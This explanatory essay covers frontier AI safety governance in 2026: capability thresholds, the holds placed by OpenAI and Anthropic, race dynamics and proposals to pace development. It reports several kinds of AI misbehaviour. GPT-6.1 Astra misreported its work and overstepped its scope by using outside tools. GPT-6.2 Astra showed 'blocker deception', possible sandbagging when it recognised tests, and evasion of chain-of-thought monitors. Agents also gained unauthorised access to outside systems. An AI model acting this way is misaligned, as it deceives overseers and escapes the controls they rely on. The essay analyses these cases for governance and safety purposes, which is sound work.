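OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Six months later, Astra did so well in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, before making a final decision, OpenAI moved work on Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted the weights more strongly and added monitoring. It also paused any work on the model that didn't meet these requirements.

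On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. With its safeguards switched off, the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a specially protected web browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The browser result matters more because the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, which ExploitBench does not test.

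Two days later, OpenAI began a broad but restricted release, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) had reported it was planning to do. Reaching the highest level in the framework changed the terms of the release but did not stop it. This follows the rules as written, which require sufficient safeguards but do not ban any level of ability.

The framework also has no level above Critical, so it can't show how much more dangerous the next model's hacking abilities are. ExploitBench can't show this either, because a model has already scored 100%. Outside testers reached different conclusions about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that the UK's AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier in cybersecurity, while tests by the firm Irregular showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.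 He suggests that OpenAI may need another level.

### The holds of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests or training. The table lists the main holds the two companies announced in the second half of the year.

| Announced | Developer | What it held back | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
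| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra without the stricter controls | It could not rule out Critical | Release began on 3 September |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release; its largest planned run | Time to strengthen safeguards | First pause lasted two weeks; the large run restarted on 28 August |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Weak containment | Resumed by 17 November, without internet access |
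| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor honesty and exceeding its authority | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | Moved from November to January at the earliest |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General releases of new frontier models; full internal use of one | Time for safety work to catch up | No end date given |

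Only the 7 August hold followed directly from a capability threshold. A better test of dangerous abilities would not have prevented most of the other holds, because the companies were worried about what their models might do without permission and whether their systems could contain the models.

OpenAI has since added rules for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls such a safety case an aspiration. A model in training changes every day, whereas a regulator can examine an aircraft design that will stay the same for decades.

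By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it went to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. Frontier models train on a cluster cut off from the internet, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to get out. If they fail, that is good evidence only that the isolation will hold against attackers of about the same ability, so OpenAI must repeat the test with each new generation.

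### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. But Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

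In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". A lazy model gives up at the first obstacle, such as a file it can't open. A model rewarded in training for getting past obstacles may also learn to get past those that someone put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which may be part of the reason it overstepped.

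OpenAI held back only the larger model. Customers could already use GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller and cheaper model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. According to the parts of its system card that thezvi quotes, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that tested it as an agent. So OpenAI appears to have largely fixed the problem with scope, but whether it fixed the problem with honesty is less clear. The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this fault, which it calls "Blocker Deception". The fault resembles one of the two for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

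The released model was therefore still worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect that OpenAI cares about. Jain called the company's bar "extremely high" but gave no number. OpenAI highlights comparisons with GPT-6 Astra, which don't show how much the new model improved on the one OpenAI held back. OpenAI also reduced the risk without changing the model's character. It expanded its monitoring and planned to give a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group.

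thezvi is less reassured by the similar alignment scores. He argues that more capable models face harder situations and are better at looking well behaved in tests, so a model that only matches its predecessor's score may in practice be less safe. He may be right about the direction, but the scores can't show by how much.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

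The Reuters report *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, carried by Global News, adds that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Anthropic also moved technical staff to safety work and started to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

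Six weeks is a substantial delay if, as Amodei writes, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent pace of about 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is just under two points. But delaying pretraining by six weeks doesn't have to delay the next release by six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use its chips during the pause for their later training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter considered Anthropic's transfer of researchers from capabilities to safety work a real sacrifice, which it could be even if the chips stayed in use. Amodei's essay says that Anthropic has given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could settle the question if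 the company lets them publish what they see.

The pause in general releases is also hard to interpret. A CNN report carried by Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back had caused "costly delays", but notes that Anthropic had kept updating Mythos and Fable in recent months. It launched Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the essay. The pause must therefore either be very recent or not cover updates of that kind.

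Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on the capabilities of later models. The aim is to slow a cycle in which each model immediately helps build the next. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

The wait sets research back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make their work 10% faster, they lose about 1.4 days of work by waiting 14 days and nine days by waiting 90. A two-week wait is therefore more useful for testing a model before it writes code or produces training data for its successor than for slowing research.

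### When models recognise the test

A safety test relies on the model behaving as it would elsewhere. If the model can detect a test, it may follow rules it would otherwise break, or it may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers call the second behaviour sandbagging.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, and a model with it fails 5% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 5%. Now suppose that a model with the ability recognises the test half the time and fails on purpose whenever it does. A model with the ability then fails 52.5% of the time, and a failure lowers the chance that the model has it only to about 34%. The developer can't reasonably rule out the danger in this second case, even though the test result is the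 same.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. It was more capable overall, but scored slightly lower on the biology tests for the High threshold. On the tests for the Critical threshold, it scored slightly higher on balance. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. thezvi's best explanation is that the model sensed the tests and held back, though he concedes that it may not have done so consciously. Ordinary differences between the tests would also fit the results.

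Developers try to catch such behaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easy to catch, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. Monitors can also check the model's actions, so they are still useful, but they are becoming less effective while OpenAI is relying on them more.

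### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who also have to raise money and compete for customers, can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

So far both companies have been willing to announce that their models have reached thresholds. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model that OpenAI rated High in AI self-improvement, and thezvi praises the company for admitting it. This is some evidence of honesty, but the companies have given up fairly little by making these announcements. None of the ratings stopped a launch, and a reputation for dangerous ability can attract customers as well as regulators.

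The self-improvement rating also leaves a lot of room for judgement. The April 2025 framework defines High as the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical would be a generation's worth of improvement, such as that from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But the tests OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra measure narrower skills. In one, the model has to use an experiment's code and logs to find out why it failed. In another, it tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Someone has to decide what results like these imply about the productivity of a whole company, and thezvi thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with experience of using the model.

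### Risks before release

Frameworks that focus on release can miss how a company uses its models internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk process to models that customers can use, but to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use that involved tools. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

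OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 describes how a model that helps with research could change the results of a safety test, produce bad training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Each of these actions might look like ordinary work, and the harm might appear only in a later model whose developers had relied on that work. Keeping the first model from the public would not prevent this.

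An unreleased model has not necessarily failed a safety test. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that the company used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, although the improvement was smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Axios it regularly trains exploratory versions it never means to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

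### What outside forecasters can't see

On 24 November, Axios reported that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but had become harder to control in internal tests. Some of these models may never be released. Staff had discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies or stopping the training of more advanced ones, but neither company had announced such a decision for its next generation. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions, according to Exame (2026).

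These are employees' accounts, and outsiders can't test the models, but one result gives the accounts some support. According to Exame, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and then presented it. The communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its mathematical library Mathlib said they had verified it. The proof could show forecasters that such an ability existed, but not how often the model succeeds or how much help it needed.

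A growing delay before release also distorts the trend that forecasters extrapolate. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves steadily by 16 points a year on the Epoch index, and the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from two months to five over the year. The public then sees only nine months of progress that year, or 12 points. Someone who extends the public trend would conclude that progress had slowed by a quarter, even though the internal rate hadn't changed.

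The error reverses when the delay shrinks. If the developer returned to a two-month delay over the following year, the public would see 15 months of progress, or 20 points, in 12 months and might mistake it for a sudden acceleration. Forecasters could correct for both errors if they knew when each model had finished training. OpenAI published that date for GPT-4, which it released seven months later, but forecasters can't make this correction for a model the developer hasn't disclosed.

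## How rivals respond, and attempts to slow down together

Suppose a company has an unreleased model that scores three points higher than any released model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the best released models improve by 16 points a year, that lead will last about ten weeks, and six more weeks of safety testing would use up more than half of it. If a rival then releases a model two points better than the previous best, only about three weeks of the lead remain, and the company has to launch soon or lose the lead before it launches. A company that has already been overtaken has no lead to protect, so it may prefer to wait for a version that puts it back in front. A rival's jump can move a release date in either direction, though in the best-documented cases companies hurried.

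### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down.
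4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

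If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(ne), again capped at 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. Surprisingly, so can knowing where each team stands. Teams that know they are nearly tied take almost no precautions, while teams with no information take moderate ones. But when one team is far ahead, this knowledge lowers the risk, because the leader can take full precautions and still keep its lead.

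The percentages depend on assumptions that fit today's companies poorly, so the model is more useful for explaining why close races are dangerous than for estimating the danger of this one. It assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies keep overtaking one another and the losers stay in business. It assumes that precautions only slow a team down, but customers will pay for an AI system that stays within its instructions. It also assumes that the teams can't negotiate. If they could, knowing about one another's progress could reduce the risk, because they would need that knowledge to check that everyone was keeping an agreement.

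### What rivals did after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a company changing its plans because of a competitor. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not released it to the general public. Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned more than 20 new products and said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, so competition affected the timing of Google's release more than the timing of its development work.

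Anthropic also had a model ready before ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude more widely once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI's release had made holding Claude back less useful, because the public could already use a model with similar abilities.

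OpenAI had considered this effect before it launched GPT-4. The GPT-4 system card (2023) describes "acceleration risk", the danger that a release makes rivals race, lowers safety standards and brings powerful AI sooner. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect this risk. The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and publicised GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. The system card also notes that quiet publicity had limited effect in recent launches where anyone could easily try the new abilities, as with ChatGPT. Nobody can check how accurate the forecasts were, because they compare the actual launch with one that never happened.

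The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value in a day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive and wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His post is good evidence that R1 changed OpenAI's schedule. The launch of o3-mini four days later is not good evidence of this, because Altman had announced three days before R1 came out that o3-mini would arrive in a couple of weeks.

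### Lead changes and crowded launch dates

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, so a company that delays a launch by six weeks risks losing most of a typical lead. In Armstrong's model, a race is most dangerous when it is this close and competitors can see each other's progress this clearly.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit how long a developer can keep an ability out of circulation by withholding it. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it used its capabilities index to estimate a lag of about three months, though heavier tuning to benchmarks may explain part of the narrowing. OpenAI expects open models to come ever closer to today's frontier and to become widely available. If the lag is three months,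 a developer that withholds a dangerous ability gives defenders about that long to prepare before attackers can get it elsewhere.

AI companies launched models close together in autumn 2026. Palazzolo reported more than a dozen new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a single month in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within nine days in November. Google followed a day later with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

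Launches this close together can easily happen by chance. Amar Ujala counted twelve major models in the six weeks to 18 November. If eight of them came from a given company's rivals and fell on random days, any launch by that company would have a better than 40% chance of coming within a day of a rival's. A company with a finished model can move its announcement by a few days to spoil a competitor's, and some of these companies may have done so. But nobody has produced a document or statement showing it, of the kind that exists for Google in 2023 and Altman in 2025.

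### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Developers' safety frameworks reflect their fear of falling behind. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

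Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that if a competitor had already created a serious danger, Anthropic's model would add little to the risk. Anthropic might then lower its safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

This reasoning works fairly well for misuse. A criminal who can get help with an attack from one unprotected model gains little from a second. It works badly for loss of control, because every poorly controlled model is another chance for something to go wrong. If each such model independently had a 2% chance of escaping human control in a year, the chance that at least one of five would escape would be nearly 10%. A developer that relaxed its controls because a rival had done so would almost double their combined risk.

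Unlike these clauses, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, promised to pause training if the company's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, except in extreme emergencies. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When the lead changes hands every few weeks, few companies ever have a significant one, so the new condition undoes most of the original pledge.

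Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next pretraining run in November, when it had no such obligation. Its shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. The rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, because Anthropic had been public for less than two weeks, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) notes that its shares had been fluctuating along with those of other AI companies. Investors may also have reasoned that a delay to a model due in 2027 would cost Anthropic little while it kept selling its current ones.

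It is also unclear whether OpenAI won customers with GPT-6.2 Astra while its rival held back. No separate sales figures for the model appear to be public, and OpenAI's study of its business users ended five days after the launch.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

In the summer of 2026, the companies began to ask for limits that would bind everyone. In June, Anthropic supported a pause, but only if several well-funded developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American. About a week later, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

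Employees followed in late July with a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the statement easier to sign.

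Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced. But each gains by continuing whatever the others do, so all of them race. A law or an enforceable agreement can remove that gain.

In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary, but that broader interventions were required. He also wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

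Six days after Pachocki's essay, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. Then, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

Amodei thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much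 of the internet.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would match it. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies often take more interest in the practices afterwards.

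The second step is legally harder because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a promise to train weaker models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, provided some of that support but has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and it relies mainly on the companies to regulate themselves, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

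### A legal waiting period

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five elements:

- risk assessments, covering training and internal use as well as release
- mandatory tests by government agencies or by organisations they license
- evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies
- a waiting period before a new frontier model may help improve later ones
- power to block training or deployment when a model passes set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security

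The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If the first generation of models took six months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, five generations would take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 ≈ 11.6 months, and any number of later ones would arrive within twelve months of the start. If work stopped for 90 days between generations, the first five would take about two years, and every later one would take at least three months. In practice, work would continue with the previous model, so the waiting period would slow progress less than this example suggests. But its effect would grow as AI became more important to research, which is when slowing down would matter most.

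Anthropic's own trial period is only 14 days, and safety work is exempt. A shorter period makes sense for a company acting alone, because the median lead lasts about seven weeks. If it waited 60 or 90 days, it could lose its lead before its new model had helped with any research, whereas a law would delay all American developers equally.

### What a limit on perplexity would measure

A law or agreement that sets capability thresholds needs a way to measure capability. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with other measurements. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance with a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits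 on AI development*.

The table converts Pachocki's losses on OpenAI's own code into perplexity and the typical probability the model gives the correct next token. This probability is a geometric average, equal to one divided by the perplexity. The result at 0.76 comes from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

| Point on OpenAI's curve | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
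|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve OpenAI's open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the last row is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants companies to adopt. The rows also differ so little that the loss would have to be measured precisely. An error of 0.06 would be enough to confuse a model at 0.76 with one at the edge of that range.

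One advantage of limiting perplexity rather than training compute is that the limit would not loosen as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given loss every eight months, then after two years a developer could stay within a compute limit and still build a model that would once have taken eight times as much. That model would have a lower loss, so a perplexity limit would catch it. Developers can also forecast loss before an expensive training run, so they could check in advance whether a planned model was likely to cross the limit.

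Loss leaves out most of what developers add after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss, it would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2, because the company's loss hardly changed in that time. A limit also wouldn't restrict longer reasoning, better tools or a thousand copies of a model working together.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because loss per token depends on how each developer divides text into tokens. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.80 per token on a text that its developer divides into 1,000 tokens, for a total loss of 800. If the developer switched to longer tokens and divided the same text into 833, the same total would give a loss of 0.96 per token. The model would appear to have dropped to a level between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although its predictions were no worse. Regulators could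 fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

Companies would still need to agree on a text for measuring perplexity. OpenAI uses private code, so other companies can't check its figures, but if OpenAI published the code, developers could train on it. A neutral body could keep a secret test set and run every company's models on it. Even then, a developer could make a powerful model look weaker by training it on less of the kind of material in the test. Pachocki acknowledges several of these weaknesses and wants perplexity to be only one of the measures.

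Publishing the curve also showed competitors more clearly how far OpenAI had progressed, a drawback Pachocki considered acceptable. In Armstrong's model, knowing about rivals' progress makes a close race more dangerous unless it leads to an agreement. By late November no other developer appeared to have accepted a limit or published comparable figures.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Society could relax these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the models.

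Altman and Brockman want a limit even on perfectly aligned AI, which goes beyond the usual argument about misbehaving systems. They think people may be unable to control something they can't understand, whatever its intentions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

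### Whether anyone could check

Any agreement needs a way to catch a company that breaks it. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A waiting period should be fairly easy to check, because an evaluator inside the company could inspect records of which models its researchers and agents had used. It would be much harder to judge whether safety had improved enough to justify a more capable model.

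Even companies that volunteered to give evaluators employee-like access have found it difficult. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers are letting evaluators in but with less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. His worry is reasonable, but evaluators with imperfect access still make lying riskier, since any of them might notice.

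### China, incumbents and Washington

Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger that China will catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American developers trained three frontier generations a year and got nothing done during a 90-day wait for each, they would lose up to nine months a year, which could use up the entire lead. They would lose much less if they kept working productively with older models during each wait.

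Amodei proposes slowing China as well. He wants Congress to pass three bills that tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to stop Chinese users from renting data centres remotely, and to protect American models from theft and distillation. This could preserve the American lead while American companies slowed down, but it makes his third step harder, because China has less reason to trust a US request for cooperation if it expects to lose access to chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's state-run Global Times describing the September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American dominance.

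Other critics suspect the companies' motives. The blogger manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, observes that a pause would be convenient for a company that would keep earning billions in revenue. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not consider Anthropic's June statement a genuine call to slow down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that only large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so those companies would end up writing the rules.

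These critics have a point, because a limit on new models would protect whoever was ahead when it took effect. But Amodei's rules would apply mainly to the few companies that train frontier models, and the 60-to-90-day wait would burden Anthropic more than a start-up that buys access to someone else's model. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new law, and states to remain free to pass stricter rules. An incumbent seeking protection would not normally ask for either.

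Safety advocates and some lawmakers argue that pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose a halt if every country took part, since his argument about authoritarian states would not apply in that case.

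Democrats made large gains in the November midterm elections, which improves the chances of an AI safety bill in the next Congress. Trump still opposes broad restrictions on AI development, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
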